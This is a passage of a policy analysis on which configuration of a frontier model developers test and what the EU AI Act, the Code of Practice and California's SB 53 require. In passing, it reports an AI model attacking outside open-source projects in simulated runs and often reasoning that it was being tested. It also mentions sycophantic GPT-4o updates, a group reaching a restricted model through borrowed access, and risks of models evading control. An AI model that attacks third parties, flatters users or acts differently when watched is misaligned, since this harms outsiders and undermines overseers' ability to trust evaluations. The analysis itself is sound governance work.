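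Refusals complicate the biological results. For its "High" threshold, which concerns help for novices, OpenAI tested a version that still refused some questions. On one set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% mark set by experts. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The lower score is closer to what a user would get from that version, and the higher one is a cautious estimate of what the model might know.

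For its "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also used a helpful-only model. It did better than the safety-trained model at predicting which viruses enter which cells and how a virus evolves, but worse on the protein task, for which OpenAI reported the better of the two scores. Removing refusals therefore did not guarantee the highest score, and testing only the helpful-only model would have understated Astra's performance on the protein task.

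Outside testers worked with different versions too. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received pre-release checkpoints with and without refusal training, plus two safeguarded configurations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with what OpenAI calls a near-final, representative version. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were weak evidence, partly because the time was short and Astra often reasoned that it was being tested.

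The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra took malicious actions such as attacking outside open-source projects in 60 of 499 simulated runs when its instructions did not mention internet access. According to TNW, the institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off. OpenAI's summary of the test in the system card does not mention the classifiers. Someone who reads only the card could therefore mistake the result for a measurement of the public product, but the result does not show how often the production safeguards would have stopped the attacks.

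OpenAI has also revised the card since the release. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical evaluations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. In the card, OpenAI warns that scores for previously released models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. In a footnote to the launch post, it adds that the GPT-5.6 Sol in the post's tables differs slightly from the one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI ran the GPT tests in its research environment or through the API, so ChatGPT's results may also differ because of system prompts and tools.

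### Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026

Anthropic, by contrast, gave its two configurations of the same weights separate names, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for selected users. Outsiders learned of both from Anthropic on the day of release. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, now keep their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access tiers.

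Separate names make it easier to tell which model a result applies to, if the developer uses them consistently. Anthropic's system card covers both Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, but its standard results on harmful requests and malicious coding are for Mythos 5.1, and the repeated tests on claude.ai cover the model with that product's system prompt. Neither set of results covers Fable 5.1 as a business would receive it through the API. Anthropic uses final snapshots by default for capability and behaviour scores, which identifies the weights tested but not always the safeguards.

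Testing Mythos 5.1 is the cautious choice for harmful requests, provided that Fable's additional safeguards only block answers. But a low rate of needless refusals on Mythos would not show how often Fable 5.1 refuses harmless requests. For example, a biology student using Fable may be blocked by a classifier that Anthropic relaxed for Mythos.

When a company publishes a comparison with another company's model, it may not show which version was tested. In its launch table for Astra, OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The public Fable 5.1 has extra cybersecurity safeguards, so the name alone does not establish whether a customer could get that result. Even with the same safeguards, the test may differ. OpenAI says in footnotes that Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading of one computer-use benchmark, and that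 Claude's scores on a design benchmark reflect three changes to the test.

Separate access also works only if it is enforced. Qiaeru reports that a Discord group reached an earlier restricted Anthropic model before the company widened access to 150 organisations in June. The group used a contractor's access and guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming conventions. A tester who had examined only the public version would have learned little about what those users could do.

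### Later changes and parallel versions

GPT-4o and Grok mainly changed after release while keeping the same name. Astra and the Fable–Mythos pair each mainly involve parallel versions of one model. Most of the releases also show a little of the other pattern.

| Release | Changes over time | Versions available at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | An update, a corrected prompt and a rollback | Old and new models during the A/B test and the rollout |
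| Grok | Prompt changes in May and July 2025; image restrictions in January 2026 | Different image access for subscribers and other users |
| GPT-6 Astra | A planned loosening of cyber safeguards | Standard access, Daybreak Blue and a stricter version for high-risk accounts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | None described here | A public version and one for selected users |

When a model changes over time, an evaluation needs a date and a record of later updates. A sycophancy score for GPT-4o from 23 April 2025 would not have described the model that ChatGPT users had three days later. When a model has parallel versions, the evaluation has to identify the users it applies to. A security researcher with Daybreak Blue and a member of the public can get different answers from Astra at the same time. An evaluation of Astra needs both kinds of information. At launch, OpenAI planned to introduce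 less restrictive cyber safeguards through Daybreak within weeks, so even a result labelled "Daybreak Blue" could become out of date.

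## What the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to evaluate

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk. Two of its points, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, bear on which version they must test. Point (a) requires providers to "perform model evaluation" with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to conduct and document adversarial testing "of the model". Point (b) requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the development, the placing on the market "or the use" of such models.

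Point (a) therefore requires a provider to test the model, but does not mention system prompts, tools or filters. Point (b) also covers risks from the model's use, but a provider can assess these with incident data, interviews or forecasts as well as with tests. The wording leaves open whether a provider must test the model in the configuration people use.

The Act also limits the risks that providers must evaluate to systemic risks. These must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A system prompt that makes a chatbot refuse more harmless questions would normally fall outside Article 55, even if every user noticed the change.

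Annex XI, which lists the technical documentation that providers must keep, comes closer to covering the whole configuration. Section 2, as reproduced by the data protection consultancy DATUREX, adds three items for models with systemic risk. Providers must describe their evaluation strategies and results. Where applicable, they must also describe their adversarial testing and any adaptations of the model, such as fine-tuning, and explain how the system's software components work together. The last item could cover a classifier or a retrieval tool, but it requires only a description, which a provider can write without having tested the model with that component.

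### The model and the system around it

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* points out that it defines a general-purpose AI model but not an AI model in general. Recital 97, an introductory paragraph that helps explain the Act's articles but is not binding on its own, gives a rough definition. It describes a model as an essential component of a system, which becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*). The weights of Claude Fable 5.1 are clearly part of the model, and the claude.ai website is clearly part of a system, but the recital leaves unclear whether a system prompt or a classifier belongs to the model or the system.

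A company can use the distinction between model and system to defend itself. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of Clearview AI, an American company whose facial recognition system was trained on up to three billion images. When regulators argued that the system violated privacy rights, Clearview replied that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from the database of facial data. Clearview could continue operating in most of the US, but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. The outcomes differed mainly because privacy laws differ, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would separate model from system under the AI Act.

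Under recital 97, the rules for general-purpose models still apply when a model is part of a system. A provider that builds its own model into its own system and releases only the system has therefore also placed the model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models used only in internal processes, but the exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

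If Fable 5.1 is a model with systemic risk, Anthropic therefore has duties under Article 55 both for the model behind claude.ai and for the one it offers through its API. However, the duty is to evaluate the model. Under Recital 97, the rules for models continue to apply when the model is part of a product, but the recital does not require a test of the whole product.

### One model from pre-training to retirement

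A duty to evaluate "the model" also depends on when one model ends and another begins. Under Recital 114, providers should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle. Under Recital 115, they should protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks, if appropriate over the same period. Neither recital defines "lifecycle", so the Commission gave its interpretation in July 2025.

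The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, which builds its general capabilities. Anything later developed from that run by the provider, or by others on its behalf, counts as the same model, before and after release. The Commission chose this broad interpretation because techniques such as quantisation, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and merging weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

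Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share their weights, would therefore count as one model. OpenAI's successive updates to GPT-4o would also count as one model if they all built on the same pre-training run. Renaming or updating a model does not end the provider's duties.

Providers must carry out the risk assessment throughout this lifecycle. The Commission suggests they might combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. It does not specify which build they should test at those points. A provider could thoroughly test a release candidate, run lighter checks on later updates and still be assessing the same model the whole time.

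The broad definition also affects models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as GPT-4o. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring these models into line with the Act, and the Commission applies this transition period to a model's entire lifecycle. Updating GPT-4o would apparently not bring the deadline forward, since the Commission would not treat the result as a new model.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so providers have a practical reason to follow them.

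### When another company changes the model

Many changes to a deployed configuration come from businesses that build on someone else's model. The European Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that not every modification or fine-tuning creates a new model. Under its guidelines, a business that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

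As a rough test, the Commission compares computing power. Let C be the training compute of the original model and m the training compute of the modification. The business becomes a provider if

m > C/3.

If a business modifying a model with systemic risk does not know C, the number of operations used to train the original model, and cannot estimate it, the limit is one third of the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations instead of C/3. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For example, if the original model was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, a business that knows this figure becomes a provider only when its own training exceeds 2 × 10^25 operations. The limit is six times lower for a business that cannot find out the figure.

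A business that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the limit takes on the duties in Article 55, because the Commission presumes that the modified model has systemic risk too. The Commission reasons that a modification of that size probably changes the risk significantly, and that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the change. It accepts that few modifications may be this large today and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

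The test does not cover most changes to a deployed configuration. Writing a new system prompt, adding a tool or removing a filter takes no training compute, and compressing the weights or briefly fine-tuning them takes little or none. A host that serves a 4-bit copy of an open model would therefore not normally become its provider. But the one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that a modification requiring little compute had significantly changed the systemic risk, for instance by removing a model's refusals.

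When a business fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, it can be unclear which of them modified the model, because the developer may keep control of the weights. The Commission judges each case separately and considers that this control may be important. If it decides that the developer made the modification, the fine-tuned version is part of the original model's lifecycle and the developer's duties extend to it.

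### What signatories of the Code agree to do

The Act leaves much of the detail to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which sets out ten safety and security commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Following the Code is not conclusive proof that a signatory complies with Article 55.

Under the Code's glossary, a single model can have many versions, which may differ in fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, for example. In risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards "and/or" versions that many people use. A version in this sense comes close to a build. The glossary's examples of differences between versions do not include system prompts, but the list is not exhaustive.

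Recital (b) of the Code states that the chapter applies to models and not to systems, but that signatories should still consider the system architecture, other software that may contain the model, and the computing resources available when the model answers, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. One reason is that these can make safeguards more or less effective.

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it assesses and reduces risk. Under Measure 1.2, the signatory runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in the framework. It can define these points by time, development stage, training compute, user access, inference compute or affordances, which include the tools a model can use. For example, it could test a model whenever the model gains a new tool. If the results give cause for concern, the signatory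 must widen its assessment or carry out a full one.

In a full assessment, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must do a full assessment before it places the model on the market and again when certain changes occur, but it does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

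After release, signatories must monitor the model. If they use it in their own products, Measure 3.5 requires them to monitor it as part of those products. OpenAI, for example, would have to monitor its model inside ChatGPT. Monitoring can mean collecting user feedback, offering rewards for finding faults, or analysing logs in ways that protect users' privacy. It does not have to include repeating the original evaluations on the current build.

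Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market for the risk in question, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. Most people may use a different version. For GPT-6 Astra's cyber risks, the most capable version on the market is arguably the one with Daybreak Blue access, so evaluators might receive that version and a helpful-only one. They would have to test standard access separately, for instance as ordinary customers.

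Before a release, the signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe every version that the company offers or uses, including any differences in their risks and safeguards, and to include the system prompt. If Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as versions of one model, its report should explain how their safeguards differ.

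The report must also justify the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, it must state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. For example, if the justification depends on a classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons, the company might list the discovery of a reliable way to bypass the classifier. A specific list would be much more useful than a vague one, because it would let the AI Office compare later changes with the original justification.

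Measure 7.3 requires the report to include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks and to explain how they compare across versions and evaluation settings. The report must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks from the fully elicited model. The company must provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, or more if the AI Office asks. These details should let a reader tell whether a low score reflects weak capabilities or effective safeguards.

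### When a change calls for a new assessment

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must reassess a model already on the market if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risks. For example, a condition that the signatory listed under Measure 7.2 may have been met, or further training, more tools or more inference compute may have materially changed what the model can do or tends to do. Changes in how people use the model or build it into systems can also be grounds, as can serious incidents, near misses and better evaluation methods.

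Such an update requires a new full assessment as well as changes to the report. If a deliberate change to the model prompts the update, and the company will put that change on the market, it must finish both before users receive the change. Otherwise, it must finish them within a reasonable time after learning of the problem.

| Change | Likely result under Measure 7.6 |
|---|---|
| The provider trains the model further and makes it materially more capable | New assessment before release |
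| The provider adds a tool that materially increases what the model can do | New assessment before release |
| The provider loosens a safeguard on which its justification depends | New assessment before release |
| A business customer puts the model to a materially different use | New assessment within a reasonable time after the provider becomes aware |
| Researchers find a method that shows earlier tests were materially inaccurate | New assessment within a reasonable time after the provider becomes aware |
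| The provider edits the system prompt without materially affecting the risk | No new assessment for this reason |

*The examples apply the measure's wording to typical changes.*

The measure gives no figure for what "materially" means. A signatory that considers a change immaterial can release it without a new assessment, subject to its own trigger points and monitoring. It has to make that judgment without the results of the tests that a full assessment would involve. The lighter evaluations can help it decide, but only if the change activates a trigger point the signatory has chosen.

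OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which came before the Code, would have been a difficult case. The update made the model agree excessively with users, which might have counted as a material change in propensities, but the measure concerns systemic risk. The Code requires every signatory to consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Sycophancy does not clearly fit any of them. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and consider public mental health when they do, so a company could have identified sycophancy as a systemic risk. It could also have decided that sycophancy was not systemic and released the update without a new full assessment.

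In May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt in a way that xAI called unauthorised. Even if such a change had materially affected a systemic risk, xAI probably could not have been expected to assess it in advance. A duty to assess planned changes before release would not have covered the answers that users saw on the day of the change.

Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. They are exempt if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". An update could therefore cover many small changes that were immaterial on their own. Until then, users might have months of access to builds that no full assessment had covered.

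The AI Office may learn of a change only after users have received it. Signatories must give the office access to an updated report within five business days of confirming the update. A signatory that the office considers to be acting in good faith can postpone the report by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim version without delay. If a deliberate change requires an assessment, the signatory must still complete the assessment before releasing the change.

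### Models that count as similarly safe

Appendix 2 of the Code lets signatories do less for a model that is as safe as an earlier one, the "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through a full assessment with an acceptable result. In the second case, the AI Office must also have received its Model Report. In either case, the signatory must know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

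The newer model must meet three conditions for each risk. First, the signatory must not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. Second, the newer model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible measurement error or a minor increase that does not materially add to the risk. Third, there must be no known difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably materially increase the risk. The signatory must also allow a sufficiently wide margin for uncertainty.

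If a model qualifies, the company does not have to obtain independent external evaluations or give outside evaluators access after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company is also exempt from the six-monthly updates. The company must still carry out a full assessment before placing the model on the market and respond to changes that materially undermine its justification.

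In these comparisons, "model" means a single version, so a company can apparently compare a new build with an earlier build of the same model. For a minor update, that seems a sensible way to avoid repeating weeks of tests. But the lightweight benchmarks would be unreliable if the harness had changed. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depended heavily on its harness, and two builds tested in the same basic harness could score equally even if one was released to users with much better tools. The third condition should prevent the company from ignoring that difference, because it covers affordances as well as scores.

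Using an older reference model is harder to justify. A model released before the Code was published on 10 July 2025 can qualify without having gone through the Code's assessment. The company must know the model well and have no reason to consider it unsafe. These requirements are useful, but a company that did not test the model thoroughly at the time may have little evidence that it is safe.

If a reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped. The newer model can stay on the market during that period. This gives the signatory time for proper tests, but users may continue to receive the model after the reason for exempting it no longer applies.

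### How realistic the tests have to be

Appendix 3 sets the standard for evaluations in a full assessment, but not for the lighter tests at trigger points. It requires results to be accurate within the test setting, reproducible, and valid as a guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Samwald and colleagues suggest that companies can show the last of these by documenting how the test environment differs from real use.

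The rules on elicitation come closest to requiring a test of the deployed configuration. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. They must also match the context in which they expect others to use it, for instance with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. To determine that context, they must consider the systems they plan to build, as well as any known uses of similar models that they cannot rule out for their own.

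A company that tested its model without tools and then sold it as a coding agent would therefore have difficulty defending its evaluation. But the Code requires only that the test scaffold be equivalent to the one in use, not identical. Equivalence is hard to establish, since *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that even new instructions within the same scaffold could change safety scores. The AI Office would have reason to ask how a company knows its test scaffold is equivalent.

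Evaluation teams must also have adequate access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and enough engineering support to find refusals that make the model seem less capable than it is. The Code does not specify how companies should correct for refusals. For Astra, OpenAI both counted refusals as correct answers and tested a helpful-only model.

A separate rule requires companies to test their safeguards, including against jailbreaks and attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. The more a company relies on its safeguards when it decides that a risk is acceptable, the more thorough this testing must be. A company whose helpful-only model fails at a dangerous task can therefore test its safeguards less thoroughly than one that relies on a classifier to justify accepting the risk.

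A signatory must normally have outside evaluators carry out evaluations to the same standard. It is excused if its model is similarly safe to a reference model, or if the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

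### Does the Code already cover deployed configurations?

There is a good case that the Code requires signatories to evaluate the model as deployed. They have to consider the software around the model, match the expected context of use and test the safeguards their conclusions depend on. They must also monitor the model inside their own products and reassess it when new tools or integrations materially change the risk. The glossary's definition of "model" includes widely used versions. Under recital (i), signatories must interpret all these commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. On this reading, a company that ignored the configuration most people use would fail to meet the Code's requirements.

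On the other reading, a provider could test one demanding configuration and argue that the conclusions apply to the rest. No measure requires a separate evaluation of every build. Under the Code, providers describe each version and give results across versions, but they do not have to provide a complete set of results for each one. They can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. They also decide, at least initially, whether a change is material and whether a scaffold is equivalent.

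For individual builds, the second reading fits the text better. The glossary's reference to widely used versions determines which versions the risk assessment must take into account. Taking a version into account can mean explaining why a test of another version also covers it. The proportionality principle in recital (c) supports this, since the Code's signatories "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate". Otherwise, a company such as OpenAI, with several access levels, API settings and products, could have to repeat the same biology evaluation dozens of times and be unlikely to learn anything new.

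The second reading has limits, because the provider has to be able to defend its argument. Suppose OpenAI tested Astra with Daybreak Blue access and found an acceptable cyber risk. If standard access differed only in blocking more requests, OpenAI could argue that it was safer. If the test instead showed an unacceptable risk, OpenAI would have to test the additional safeguards in standard access before concluding that it was safe enough. It would still have to restrict Daybreak Blue or make it safe, since that version is also on the market.

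The argument is weaker for harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks, because a persona or system prompt can make a model more manipulative without making it more capable. A companion app's provider would therefore need a good reason not to test the persona that users meet. The Code does not mention personas, but the duty to match the expected context of use supports such a test.

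So a signatory that evaluated only bare weights would probably breach the Code if people used the model with tools or if its safety depended on filters. A signatory that tested a realistic configuration and gave convincing reasons for extending the results to other configurations would probably comply. The AI Office's view of those reasons will depend on how precisely the Model Report describes the versions and the differences between them.

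### Providers that do not sign

Article 55 applies to providers whether or not they sign the Code. Under the European Commission's guidelines, non-signatories must show by other adequate means that they comply, and report their measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the Code. A company that opts out of the safety chapter also cannot rely on the Code to show that it meets the duties that chapter covers.

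Non-signatories do not have to use the Code's definition of a version or its rules on updates. A company could propose to repeat its full tests whenever its weights change and to run shorter tests after each change to the system prompt. That might cover deployed builds more closely than the Code does. A company could also propose something weaker, but the AI Office could compare it with the Code.

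The Commission expects to know less about how non-signatories comply, so it may send them more requests for information and model access. It will typically also want more detail about modifications throughout a model's lifecycle. This gives companies an incentive to sign. It also means the office might learn more about a non-signatory's deployed builds than about those of a signatory whose reports it accepts.

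The Commission could also make a code binding throughout the EU by approving it through an implementing act. The Code is a temporary tool until harmonised standards are ready. Providers that follow such standards are legally presumed to comply with the corresponding duties, which is stronger protection than the Code offers. A standard could define a build, set numerical limits for material changes or require tests of particular configurations. The Commission can also amend or withdraw its guidelines, including in response to court rulings or experience with enforcement.

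### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm COBALT. The amended Act still treats models and systems separately. Article 2, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists both providers that release AI systems and providers that place general-purpose models on the market.

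The Omnibus also added a prohibition that depends much more directly on the deployed configuration. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate sexual material showing children, or intimate material showing people without their consent. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that providers may not release a system intended to produce such material. They also may not release a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.

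Recital 12 lists safeguards at several layers, from cleaned training data and refusal training to prompt guardrails, classifiers and limits on use. The safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get around them. The prohibition does not stop providers from developing the technical capability, so a test showing only that an image model could produce such material would not establish a breach. The provider of a service such as Grok's image editor would need evidence about the system with its prompts, filters and access rules in place.

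## What California's SB 53 requires developers to test and disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a description of how they assess catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the results. It does not require them to evaluate their models, whereas the EU AI Act requires this of providers of models with systemic risk. Whether a developer must test the model as deployed under SB 53 therefore depends mostly on the developer's own published description.

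### The models and developers covered

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If C is the compute of the original run and m₁, m₂ and so on are the compute of later modifications, a foundation model becomes a frontier model when

C + m₁ + m₂ + … > 10^26.

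A model first trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would cross SB 53's threshold of 10^26 if its developer used another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so some models fall under Article 55 but not under SB 53.

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model, or started to, and has used or intends to use that much compute on it. The definition excludes a host that only serves someone else's weights, and it appears to exclude a business that fine-tunes a frontier model with little compute of its own. Either could change the system prompt, the filters or the numerical precision for many users without taking on any duties under SB 53. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

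SB 53 is less clear about whether "model" includes the software around the weights. It defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Weights combined with a system prompt and classifiers would fit that description. But a frontier model is one that a developer trains, and developers don't train system prompts. The definition of "deploy" also mentions "combination with other software", which suggests that the other software is not part of the model. The narrower reading, which excludes this software, seems better, although the risks SB 53 covers include those from a model's use and deployment.

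Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Anthropic therefore deployed Mythos 5.1 when it gave vetted organisations access for their own work, even though the public could not use it. OpenAI did not deploy Astra when it sent SecureBio a checkpoint to test. An A/B test is harder to classify, because the company wants to evaluate the new version while the users want answers to their questions. If only the company's purpose counts, the company could serve a modified model to some users before publishing anything about it.

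SB 53 is also limited to catastrophic risk. The risk must be that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
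- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 and the altered Grok prompt of that May would almost certainly fall outside this definition. Harm involving a scaffold could still qualify, because the law excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to it. If an agent built on Astra carried out a cyberattack, OpenAI could not dismiss the risk merely because another company had supplied the tools.

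### What developers must publish

All frontier developers have some duties, but the ones that concern risk assessment apply only to large developers.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about the model | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | All frontier developers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers |
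| Protect safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | All frontier developers |
| Write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers |
| Summarise catastrophic-risk assessments in the transparency report | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments about internal use | Large frontier developers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about following the framework | Large frontier developers |

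The basic facts in the transparency report are the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and generally applicable restrictions on its use. A smaller frontier developer could provide all of this without running any safety tests.

A large developer must also publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it conducted under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. It can put all of this in a system card. SB 53 does not require the developer to specify in the summary which snapshot was tested, which safeguards were on or which tools the model had. A developer could summarise results for a helpful-only model and a safeguarded one without explaining which users received a version like either one.

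The duty to list restrictions also reveals little about parallel versions of a model. OpenAI would have to disclose that Astra refuses advanced cyber requests under standard access, if that is a "generally applicable" restriction. The extra refusals for accounts OpenAI considers high-risk might not qualify, because they apply only to some users.

Developers can redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. A company might have good reason to conceal how its classifiers work, but would find it harder to justify concealing whether they were switched on during a test.

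Large developers must separately send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer communicates to the office. OpenAI's tests of Astra on simulated internal coding work could inform such a summary. The public would not see it, because these reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act.

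### Whether any test is compulsory

The frontier AI framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. These include setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying mitigations, using third parties, and managing risk from internal use. The developer chooses the thresholds and the methods. It could measure biological knowledge with multiple-choice questions or have experts spend a week testing a helpful-only model, and SB 53 does not rank either method above the other.

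The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, shortly before the bill passed, says that developers must disclose "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks". The word "whether" implies that a company could lawfully disclose that it does not assess a particular risk. A framework with no assessments at all would be much harder to defend, because the framework must address how the developer assesses its thresholds. Courts must also interpret the Act liberally in favour of its purposes. In practice, a large developer probably has to assess something, but it can choose what and how.

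SB 53 comes closest to requiring a test of the deployed configuration in its provision on the decision to deploy. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments and the "adequacy of mitigations" as part of that decision. A company that relies on a classifier to block questions about weapons can hardly review the classifier's adequacy using results from a model without it. But it might rely on tests of the classifier alone, or on results from an earlier model, and still have conducted a review.

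OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows what a company may promise under this law. OpenAI commits to testing covered models before deployment with scalable evaluations that measure proxies for whether a model has reached a higher risk tier. It also considers red-teaming, other evidence, and the risk that remains given its safeguards. If that risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further mitigation.

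OpenAI also treats the capabilities it elicits from a model in one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model may later do, because scaffolds and elicitation methods improve. This is a sensible response to results like Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, but the company still decides how much improvement to allow for. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI expects monitoring after release to work better than evaluating the model beforehand. Monitoring would at least cover the builds people use, though only after they have begun using them.

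OpenAI commits to testing covered "models" before deployment. A build with a new system prompt could count as a model that OpenAI has already evaluated. To argue that the company had to test that build separately, a regulator would need either a more specific promise from OpenAI or evidence that the new prompt had made the earlier evaluation inadequate.

### When a model is "substantially modified"

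SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report for "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define "new" or "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they determine when their models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to write a framework, so they may never have to explain how they decide which models qualify.

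An earlier draft of the bill would have required large developers to explain when a modification was substantial enough for them to "conduct additional assessments" and publish a report, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025. The final text mentions only the disclosures. A developer that substantially modifies a model must publish summaries of the assessments it conducted under its framework, but the law does not expressly require it to conduct new ones.

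The July draft would have required other disclosures that help readers judge a result. Developers would have had to describe their testing procedures, how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments, how much access outside testers had before release, and what limits the company had placed on those testers. Under that draft, OpenAI would have had to disclose that Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra. OpenAI published this anyway, but another company could now omit such details and report only the extent to which outsiders were involved.

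Companies can adopt different definitions of substantial modification. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its compliance plan, on 19 December 2025. In its announcement, Anthropic also said it wanted a federal law under which developers would publish system cards at deployment and update them if they "substantially modified" their models. Anthropic did not explain the phrase there, so companies could also choose their own definitions under its proposal unless Congress supplied one.

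OpenAI's approach may be closer to the EU Code's. Its framework serves both SB 53 and the Code of Practice, and requires the company to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that updates are required if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. Blockport places this rule under the framework's EU provisions, so the rule does not establish what OpenAI considers a substantial modification in California. If OpenAI used the same criteria for both, connecting an unchanged model to a new tool could require a new transparency report.

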